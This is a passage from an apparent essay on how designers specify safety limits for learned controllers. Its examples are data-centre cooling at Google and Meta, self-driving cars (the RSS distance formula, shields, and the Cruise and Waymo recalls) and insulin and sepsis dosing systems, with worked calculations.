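BCOOLER grew out of work on Google's data centres. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe a system that recommended settings to human operators. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the plant outside its operating limits.

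Two years later, Google let a newer program control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the program checked each action against the operators' list of limits. The local control system then checked it again against its own limits. If the program broke a limit, the plant switched to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the conventional rules at any time.

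Google also kept the agent within a narrower range than the plant could handle, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some of the possible savings. Efficiency improved by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, an increase they attribute to more data. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A designer who doesn't know exactly where danger begins can thus start with cautious limits and accept that the plant will use more electricity than necessary. Cooling plants are well suited to this because a cautious setting still cools the building, whereas too much caution in the aircraft case produces constant alarms.

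Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning is open to dispute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source showing that it is, though Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's. The label matters little for how designers specify limits, because both systems combine limits from operators with learned predictions.

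The savings are harder to assess. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% figure drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) gives some evidence that detailed knowledge of the dynamics isn't necessary. Its agent began with little prior knowledge and learned to regulate a server floor in a large data centre safely after a few hours of exploration.

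### How much harm a bad decision can do

In an office or a shopping centre, an hour of poor cooling makes people uncomfortable, and the building soon recovers. Failures in a data centre can do more harm. Meta (2022) warned that a single miscalculation during an experiment on a live data centre could cause a loss of power. In July 2022, Google had to shut down part of its London operation when several redundant cooling systems failed at once in extreme heat. According to TechRadar's *Google says it shut down a key data center*, the failure disrupted cloud services and terminated customers' virtual machines. Google blamed the equipment and the weather, but a loss of cooling can disrupt customers' work whatever controls the plant, and they can't recover the lost time even if the servers survive.

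Meta responded to this risk by training its agent in a simulator and letting it control only how much air the fans supply. The agent works within fixed operating limits, which for most of Meta's existing data centres are 65 to 85°F (18 to 30°C) and 13 to 80% relative humidity, according to *Simulator Based Reinforcement Learning for Data Center Cooling Optimization* (2024). In a pilot that began in 2021, the agent reduced the fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and temperatures never left the specified range.

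Restricting the agent to one setting also reduces the number of rules to write. Luo and colleagues explain that BCOOLER needed many more limits than Google's system because it also controlled the number of chillers and pumps. But Meta's simulator requires knowledge that an operating envelope does not provide, including the building's geometry and materials and the efficiency of its equipment.

### Trials and deployments since 2024

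Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without a simulator, using past records from a commercial data centre in China. During 2024, the agent controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours in total. The operator first let it run four of the 11 units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. Until that last stage, conventional controllers ran the remaining units.

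The data centre had a strict limit ρ on the temperature T of the air that reaches the servers. Zhan and colleagues turned it into a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

Two degrees below the limit this expression is 0.13, at the limit it is 0.69, and two degrees above it is 2.13. Unlike an indicator cost, the penalty rises before the temperature reaches the limit. They added a similar penalty for the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit, and drew on the on-site engineers' experience to set its threshold. The operator's main temperature limit leaves out this kind of informal knowledge.

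Neither penalty forbids anything, so the agent could let the room get warmer to save energy. The saving could be considerable because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan that runs 10% slower uses 27% less power. Zhan and colleagues observed no violations in 2,000 hours. If each hour counts as an independent trial, that result is still compatible with up to about 13 violations a year, at 95% confidence.

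They report savings of 14 to 21% compared with conventional control. The largest savings come from autumn runs, while the conventional results used for comparison come from two days in May. The percentages also cover only the air-cooling units, which in one room used about 24 kW, compared with 550 kW for the servers. BCOOLER's savings of 9 and 13% are for a whole chiller plant, and Meta's 20% is for fans. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what other operators will save.

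Meta has gone furthest beyond a trial. According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has extended its method to its air-cooled data centres, although the savings it quotes still come from the pilot. Evidence elsewhere is thinner, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms. The review also describes a newer method that checks temperatures rack by rack instead of assuming that the whole room is equally warm. One rack can overheat while the average temperature stays within its limit, so even a familiar limit may be incomplete.

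The plants are changing too. Most of Meta's newest data centres for AI cool their processors with liquid, but the envelope of 65 to 85°F applies to air. Fortune (2026) reports that the coolant in a new Nvidia design can be as warm as 45°C, much warmer than in earlier systems. Manufacturers can specify a maximum temperature for new equipment, but BCOOLER's designers also depended on people who had run their plants for years and could recognise bad combinations of settings.

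## Cars: safe distance and traffic rules

BCOOLER's designers could ask a handful of managers which combinations of settings were bad. Designers of self-driving cars can ask millions of people, and legislators have already written down many of the rules. But the law often requires reasonable care without giving a number, and a court decides after an accident whether the driver took it. For a program that controls a car, designers have to specify beforehand how many metres of distance count as reasonable.

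### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to supply such numbers. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas for five common-sense rules:

- do not hit another car from behind;
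- do not cut in recklessly;
- do not insist on your right of way;
- be careful where you can't see far;
- if you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

The rules don't depend on how the driving program works, so they can also constrain a learned policy. The paper describes a planner that uses reinforcement learning to choose between manoeuvres such as following one car or overtaking another.

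In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't require it to avoid every accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop neighbouring cars from swerving into it. By the strict definition, that car is in a dangerous state whatever it does, so a rule forbidding such states would prevent it from driving at all. To write the RSS rule, a designer needs a view of who is to blame for a collision as well as knowledge of how cars move.

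They wanted a formula because they did not believe test drives could establish safety. They estimate that human driving carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per hour, and they think society will expect one in a billion from machines. Testing for that would take about 30 billion miles and would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Even the human standard is hard to confirm, because a car that averages one fatal accident per million hours still has about a 37% chance of getting through a million hours without any. Simulators don't solve the problem either, since a simulator may correctly predict how people react to one driving policy and be wrong about the next.

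The simplest formula in RSS gives the distance that a car should keep from the one in front. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. It then brakes, perhaps only gently. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's strongest acceleration during that time. The weakest braking that the rear car will apply is b_own, and the strongest braking it expects from the front car is b_front.

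In this example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b_own is 4 m/s² and b_front is 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v_r·ρ | distance covered during the response at the initial speed | 20 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | extra distance because the car is still accelerating | 1 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) | distance the rear car needs to brake from 22 m/s | 60.5 m |
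| v_f² / (2·b_front) | distance the front car covers while braking | 25 m |

The third term, v²/(2b), is the stopping distance from the example of the car and the wall. The formula subtracts the fourth term because the front car also moves forward before it stops. The result is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end. The rear car brakes more weakly, so once both have the same speed, the gap keeps shrinking until they stop.

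Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation "dangerous" as soon as the gap falls below d. This is a looser use of the word than in earlier sections, because a car that then responds properly will still avoid the collision. During the response time, the car must not accelerate at more than a, and afterwards it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the assumptions hold, a car that follows this rule from the start never hits the car in front. Each dangerous episode begins with a gap that is just large enough and ends with a safe gap or a standstill, so the same argument covers the next episode. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, so the reasoning is unlikely to contain a mistake.

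The rule also works with many cars. The program calculates the highest acceleration allowed by the rule for each nearby car, then applies the lowest of these limits. If the limit for one car is an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the limit for another requires braking at 4 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. BCOOLER's limits sometimes contradicted each other, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to avoid such contradictions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, this could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

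### Assumptions about brakes and other drivers

The formula follows from elementary physics, and any engineer can check it, but its input values are much harder to justify. In the next table, both cars are still travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Situation | b_own | b_front | Safe distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original assumptions | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
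| Rear car's braking halved | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 117 m |
| Both cars' braking halved | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 92 m |
| Only front car's braking halved | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 31.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 4 m/s² | no limit | 81.5 m |

Worn tyres on the rear car could explain the second row, and rain could explain the third. The fourth row shows what happens if a designer remembers that rain weakens the front car's brakes but forgets that it also weakens the rear car's. The formula then gives 31.5 metres when the rear car needs 92. The formula is the kind of task-level knowledge that Marchesini and colleagues assume designers have. Its parameters are claims about the dynamics and other drivers, and they can be wrong even if the formula is right.

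A manufacturer can measure b_own on a test track, much as the designers of the TurtleBot3's rules measured its turning distance, though b_own will vary with the road and the load. The rear car cannot measure b_front. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the designer assumed 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25. A car that followed at exactly 56.5 metres and responded in the slowest permitted way would need another 5 metres to stop, and would hit the front car at about 6 m/s (23 km/h).

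The designer could cautiously assume that the front car can stop instantly, which raises the distance to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would stop traffic from flowing normally. Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 4.5 metres long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,180 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres and about 590 with gaps of 117 metres.

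They conclude that regulators should set the parameters, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another. This is sensible, but it implies that designers don't know the most important number and that somebody has to choose it. The choice is even clearer in the formula for two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, because physics does not determine how they should share the braking. Both cars must be able to stop, but under RSS the one on the wrong side must brake harder. If that car brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², and the other values stay the same, the safe distance is about 183 metres.

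IEEE 2846, an industry standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must at least consider in a set of driving scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. The standard does not set numerical values, so a company that follows it has to consider b_front but still has to decide whether 8 m/s² is a reasonable figure.

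### Shields in driving simulators

With RSS, people work out the safe distance and a program enforces it. A designer can also give a computer a model of the traffic and have it work out which actions to block. Cano Córdoba (2025) tested this kind of system, called a shield, on simulated cars in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology. One set of tests used the CARLA driving simulator. Another set had a car park itself in a lot with pedestrians and compared the shield with automatic emergency braking, which is already common in ordinary cars.

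The shields in CARLA account for delayed observations. A driving program always works with slightly old data, because sensors and computers take time. A shield that ignores the delay checks whether an action would have been safe a moment ago. A delay-resilient shield permits only actions that are safe in every state the traffic could have reached since then. Under RSS, if the sensor data are 0.3 seconds old and the designer adds this to the response time of 1 second, the safe distance in the first example grows from 56.5 to 66.5 metres.

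The parking shields are probabilistic and block actions whose risk is too high. To calculate the risk, Cano Córdoba needed a model of how the car responds to steering and braking and another of how the pedestrian walks, with positions and speeds divided into a finite number of steps. Cano Córdoba then had to compare the car model with the behaviour of the simulated vehicle. Much of this work would have to be repeated outside the car park, because a motorway or a much heavier vehicle would need different models, whereas an engineer can adapt the RSS formula by changing four numbers.

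A shield that guards against everything possible in the model can also be too cautious. Suppose pedestrians in the model can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction. Someone standing a metre from the lane could then be in it half a second later. A car at 14 m/s (50 km/h) travels 7 metres in that time and needs more than 12 metres to stop, even braking at 8 m/s², so the shield would slow it down for nearly everyone waiting at the kerb. A probabilistic shield can let the car drive on, but then the designer has to estimate how often people step out. The aircraft designers faced the same choice with their intruder, but they could at least assume that no pilot wants a collision, whereas a small child may not see the car.

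The model also limits what a shield can prevent. If the model represents pedestrians as points on the road around the car, it has no state for a person lying underneath the car, so the shield can't account for the risk of driving on.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Whether a car near a wall is safe depends on its speed as well as its position, as in the earlier braking example. Braking too hard can also harm passengers, even without a collision. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields for rules about speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

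They calculate speed, acceleration and jerk from past positions. Suppose a car's positions, one second apart, are 0, 10, 20 and 24 metres. Its speeds over the three intervals are 10, 10 and 4 m/s. The accelerations are the differences between these speeds, 0 and −6 m/s², and the jerk is the difference between the accelerations, −6 m/s³. A speed rule therefore needs two positions, an acceleration rule three and a jerk rule four.

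The shield has to block actions that break a rule immediately and actions that make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car is 80 metres along a road with a wall at 100 metres, and its speed can fall by at most 2 m/s each second. If the car was at 78 metres a second ago, it can stop where it is. If it was at 70 metres, it will travel at least another 8, 6, 4 and 2 metres, which takes it exactly to the wall. The current position is the same in both cases, so the shield has to store the previous position to tell them apart.

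Remembering positions makes the calculation much larger. On a road with 100 possible positions, there are 100 million sequences of four. For a jerk rule, Cano and colleagues store only three positions, because each possible next position supplies the fourth, and that leaves a million sequences. They prove that no smaller memory is enough in general. They also save time by applying the speed rule first and discarding every sequence that breaks it, or is bound to break it, before considering acceleration and jerk. In their experiments, both measures substantially reduced the amount of computation.

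This approach needs less foresight from the designer than a hand-written safety property. The designer of the braking car's rule had to work out that danger begins 25 metres from the wall. Here, the designer states the limits and provides a model of the road and the car, including how far disturbances can push the car off course. The program then finds the states from which the car can't avoid breaking those limits. A memory of past readings would also have let the TurtleBot3's rules account for how fast a cylinder was moving.

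The limits can conflict, however. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 25 metres. If the designer caps braking at 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, the car needs 67 metres. When something blocks the road 40 metres ahead, the car must either brake uncomfortably hard or crash. Human drivers know that crashing is worse, but a specification that only requires the car to respect both limits does not rank them, so the designer has to specify which one takes priority.

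### Rules that depend on seeing

All of these methods rely on accurate information about the car's position and surroundings. RSS needs the distance and speed of the car in front, and a rule about pedestrians can only apply to pedestrians the car has detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to be able to detect every object. If each system misses an object once in 10,000 cases, both miss it once in 100 million, but only if their failures are independent, and heavy snow might affect both.

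In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) present a shield that accounts for perception errors. Their test case is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. In the simulation, a small TurtleBot4 robot took the aircraft's place. The perception network sorts each image into one of 15 states, which combine five sideways positions with three headings. The controller can go left, right or straight on.

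A normal shield treats the network's best guess of the state as correct. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to replace the guess with a list of states. They run the network on images for which they know the true state and record how much confidence it assigned to that state. They use these records to choose a confidence cut-off, so that the list of all states above it includes the true one in, say, 95% of cases. The shield then permits an action only if it would be safe in every state on the list.

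Suppose the aircraft is close to the left edge and the network can't distinguish between "left edge, pointing left" and "left edge, pointing straight ahead". If a right turn is safe in both states but going straight is safe only in the second, the shield permits the right turn. But if the list contains both "left edge, pointing left" and "right edge, pointing right", no action is safe in both, so the agent has no permitted action.

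In the tests, requiring the lists to include the true state more often made them longer, so the aircraft left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. With a 95% requirement, it also completed more runs than with a normal shield, but at 99% and 99.5% it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait for help, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

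The percentages are also less reassuring for a car than they look. If a car processes ten images a second and each list has a 0.5% chance of omitting the true state, an omission will occur about once every 20 seconds. Most of these errors will be harmless, because the same action is usually safe in neighbouring states. Scarbro and colleagues also have no proof yet that each permitted action is safe with the chosen probability. They calibrated the network on images from an aircraft that moved at random, whereas a shielded aircraft will see a different mix of images. Their proof for perfect perception gives only a weak guarantee over long runs. If the shield tolerates a 10% risk for each action and the agent never gets stuck, the proof limits the probability of failure within 30 steps only to 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

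Better perception doesn't help when a person is hidden from every sensor. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Based on its own model, Waymo also said an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

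If Waymo's figures are right and the braking was constant, a car that started at just under 16 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped in time. The outcome depended on the car's speed as it passed a place where a child might be hidden. RSS has a rule for such places, but someone still has to decide how fast a hidden child might run out, and therefore how slowly every car should pass a school. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

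### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Two other series of events show how safety rules fail on real roads. Both involve complete commercial driving systems, so neither directly tests a reinforcement learning method. They are still evidence about what designers know, because both companies employed experts and had strong reasons to get their rules right.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran over her and stopped. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, it then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Prosecutors later said the car had not detected her there (Local News Matters, 2024).

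Pulling over after a collision is normally good advice, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's designers gave the car a reasonable rule that lacked an exception. Cruise's recall filing, quoted by NHTSA, described the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary" when a pullover was not the right response. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

Cruise's designers had apparently not provided for a person ending up under the car after someone else had hit her. They already knew that dragging a person is harmful, and the dynamics were not the difficulty. A rule such as "do not move while a person is under the car" would not have been enough, because the car did not detect her. A more useful rule would require the car to stay where it is after hitting a pedestrian, regardless of where that person is now. The car would then only have to recognise what it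 had hit. Designers who know the limits of their sensors can sometimes base a rule on a condition that is easier to observe.

The gap in the rule would also have been hard to find by testing. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes the company's estimate that, without the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet that drives 5 million miles has about a 39% chance of such a collision if one occurs every 10 million miles on average, and about a 5% chance if one occurs every 100 million. This supports Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' doubts about test mileage, but their formula for following distance would not have closed the gap.

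Cruise left key details of the crash out of its report to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It also accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, as Claims Journal (2024) reports. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

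### Waymo and the school buses

In Waymo's case, the rule already existed in Texas law, which requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. The rule has the form of a temporal logic formula because the duty to remain stopped lasts until the signals end. Waymo's designers knew about the rule, and the cars often slowed down or stopped for a bus, but some then drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

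Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software also contained features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to make way.

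A driver should wait for a school bus and should also not block one. The designers needed to specify which rule took priority, and to check that priority again after changing a different part of the program. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer put making way ahead of staying stopped. The company installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

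The violations continued. Waymo and the Austin school district recorded them differently, and the district's count was higher. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a November 2025 email from an NHTSA official, referred to 19 documented incidents in the city. By late January, the district had counted 23. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

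The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

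A person could help the stuck agents in Scarbro and colleagues' tests, and BCOOLER's designers relied on people to step in when its decisions looked wrong. In this case, though, the car had stopped, as the law requires, and moved off after a human assistant wrongly reported that the bus's signals were inactive. The November update could put the rules in the right order, but it could not make them apply after such a report. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the cause.

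Five other vehicles also passed the same bus that morning, so knowing a traffic rule doesn't guarantee following it. Comparing Waymo's violations with those of human drivers is a fair way to judge how much risk its cars add, but the comparison doesn't explain why the cars broke a rule that the company had set out to program.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

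## Drug dosing: insulin and sepsis

The same dose of a drug can help one patient and harm another. To write a safety rule for dosing, a designer has to know which states of the body are unsafe and which doses lead to them. For insulin, doctors largely agree on which states are unsafe, but it is hard to predict what a dose will do. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors disagree about both which states are unsafe and what a dose will do.

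### Glucose limits and delayed insulin

Many people with diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood glucose. High glucose damages the body over years, whereas low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can make a person confused or unconscious within hours. Doctors have numerical thresholds for both. In the hospital trial reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a target range of 70–180 mg/dL (3.9–10.0 mmol/L). They counted a reading below 54 mg/dL as clinically significant hypoglycaemia, and a reading below 40 mg/dL, or any episode in which the patient needed another person's help, as severe.

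The American Diabetes Association sets different glucose goals for different settings and patients. Its 2026 standards advise hospitals to start or step up treatment when glucose reaches 180 mg/dL at least twice in 24 hours, according to NEJM Clinician, and to aim for 100–180 mg/dL around surgery, according to Guideline Central (2026). Most adults should spend more than 70% of the time in the target range, but Medical Dialogues' *ADA 2026 Guidelines Recommend Earlier Use of Diabetes Technology and Personalized Care* reports looser goals for some older people with complex illnesses. These goals differ in how tightly to control glucose, but none makes a reading of 50 mg/dL acceptable, so a designer can define the most urgent part of the unsafe region with a single number.

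The dynamics are harder because injected insulin keeps working for hours. Suppose, for simplicity, that a dose acts evenly over four hours and that each unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL in total. The patient injects 4 units at noon, has fully digested lunch by 2 pm and eats nothing more. At 2 pm, 2 of the 4 units have not yet acted.

| Reading at 2 pm | New dose | Units still to act | Further fall | Final reading |
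| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 mg/dL | none | 2 | 80 | 50 mg/dL |
| 190 mg/dL | none | 2 | 80 | 110 mg/dL |
| 190 mg/dL | 2 units | 4 | 160 | 30 mg/dL |

A reading of 130 is well inside the target range, yet this patient's glucose will fall below 54 even without another dose. This state is already dangerous for a dosing program, which can withhold insulin but can't remove it, although the patient can still eat something sugary. At 190, a program that uses only the current reading and aims for 110 would give 80/40 = 2 units. The noon injection would have brought glucose down to 110 by itself, so the extra dose causes severe hypoglycaemia.

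A rule can allow for the delay by counting the insulin that is still active. If G is the reading, s the fall per unit, a the number of active units and u the new dose, the rule forbids u whenever

G − s·(a + u) < 70

At a reading of 190, this rule allows the patient in the example at most 1 more unit. If another patient's glucose falls by only 20 mg/dL per unit, the same rule allows 4. The designer can write one rule for everybody but has to know s for each patient. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, suggest that such differences may limit the use of reinforcement learning in medicine, because designers have to tune the algorithm to each person. The value of s also changes over time. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, list diet, physical activity, stress and changes in metabolism among the factors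 that a fixed insulin plan can't adjust for.

Doctors already use hand-written dosing rules that account for the delay before a dose's effect is visible. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard ones. For premixed insulin, the doctor adjusts the morning dose according to the glucose reading before supper. If that reading is below 80 mg/dL, the dose falls by 2 units. Between 80 and 109 it stays the same, and above that it rises by 2, 4 or 6 units. The rule is weak because it uses the same steps for everyone. A change of 2 units is 20% of the dose for a patient who takes 10 units and 4% for one who takes 50.

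### Insulin dosing in hospital patients

Wang and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning system to personalise these decisions. They had records from 12,981 patients with type 2 diabetes at hospitals in Shanghai, and used some of these records to train a patient model, a neural network that predicts how glucose will respond to a dose. They then trained a second network, the policy, on the patient model, so that it could try doses without risk to anyone.

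The system's reward depends on the glucose reading and is −1 for any reading below 70 mg/dL. A reading of 65 therefore gets the same penalty as a reading of 35, although the first is a mild low and the second is an emergency. Wang and colleagues also penalised the policy during training for moving away from the doses that clinicians had given, which kept its advice within the usual range. The system could recommend between 1 and 40 units, but those limits alone do not make a dose safe, since 4 units were too many for the patient with the reading of 190.

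Even with tens of thousands of days of treatment to learn from, the patient model was too inaccurate to serve as a safety check. Its glucose predictions for the following day were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL), more than twice the 16 mg/dL gap between the bottom of the target range and clinically significant hypoglycaemia.

In the trial, a doctor therefore made the final check, confirming or rejecting the dose twice a day. Sixteen patients took part for up to five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and the time patients spent below the target range stayed at just over 1%. None had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no comparison group, and patients who enter hospital to get their glucose under control would probably improve under any competent doctor. With 16 patients, seeing no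 severe episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence.

Ying and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier trial, made the comparison it lacked. They randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to five days of treatment by either a system from their group's previous work or senior physicians. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the system and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the system if it was no more than 6 points worse, so it passed. Neither group had a reading below 40.

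Doctors reviewed every recommendation in this trial too, and adopted 752 of 760. Either the doses were nearly always good or doctors had begun to approve them without much scrutiny, and the trial can't show which. The trial does show that the combination works in an endocrinology ward with standard meals. At home, where people eat and exercise as they like, the dynamics vary more and no doctor checks the dose each morning.

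Results from one group of patients also don't transfer fully to another. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a system trained on 5,228 patients, whose average dosing error rose from 0.9 units in the internal test to 1.90 in the external one. Clinicians' error rose much less, from 1.97 to 2.24. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses diabetes as a testbed for this general problem. The latest systematic review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, covers randomised trials of everything from dose advice to automated pumps, and warns that "AI-assisted" refers to more than one technology. Good results from one kind of system are therefore weak evidence for the others.

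### The AI Clinician

Sepsis can lead to septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They first give fluids through a drip, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight (about 2 litres for a 70 kg adult). If the shock persists, they then give vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. No single pressure target suits every patient, and doctors still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors.

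Komorowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, tried to learn that balance from hospital records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes their system, which divides the treatment of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states. For each state, it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative otherwise.

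The main evidence for the policy was that patients whose doctors had given roughly the recommended doses were less likely to die. A useless policy could produce the same pattern. Suppose 5% of mildly ill patients and 40% of severely ill patients die, and doctors give vasopressors only to the severely ill. A policy that never recommends vasopressors would match the treatment of the mildly ill, so mortality would be 5% where doctors "followed" the policy and 40% where they did not. The lower mortality therefore does not support the conclusion in the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* that such systems improve outcomes far beyond what a clinician learns in a lifetime.

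Importance sampling is a more formal way to judge a policy from old records, but its result can depend on a handful of patients. It gives a patient's record more weight if the new policy would have been likely to choose the same doses. At each four-hour step, the method multiplies the weight by π₁(a|s)/π₀(a|s), the probability of the recorded dose under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. If doctors gave that dose half the time and the new policy always would, the ratio is 2. Over three days, or 18 steps, a record with a ratio of 2 at every step counts 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times as much as one with a ratio of 1 throughout.

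Different methods of estimating a policy's performance can also contradict each other. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, scored ten sepsis policies, including naive ones such as random doses, with higher scores being better. With importance sampling, their own policy came first with −3.51, while a standard deep learning method scored −3.79 and random doses scored −3.84. By another common estimate, their policy came last with −3.08, while giving every patient the maximum dose scored −0.19. Such scores should not be used to choose a treatment for a dangerous illness.

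Averaging over four-hour blocks can also hide the low blood pressure that prompted treatment. Clinicians typically set a target pressure and give vasopressors until the patient reaches it, according to a 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues that Fang and colleagues cite. That can happen well within one block. If a patient's pressure is 50 at 1 pm and a vasopressor brings it to 70 by 1:20, the average from 1 to 5 pm is close to 70. Based on this average alone, the patient appears to have had normal pressure while receiving a vasopressor, so a program may treat the drug as unnecessary.

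### Four hazards without clear thresholds

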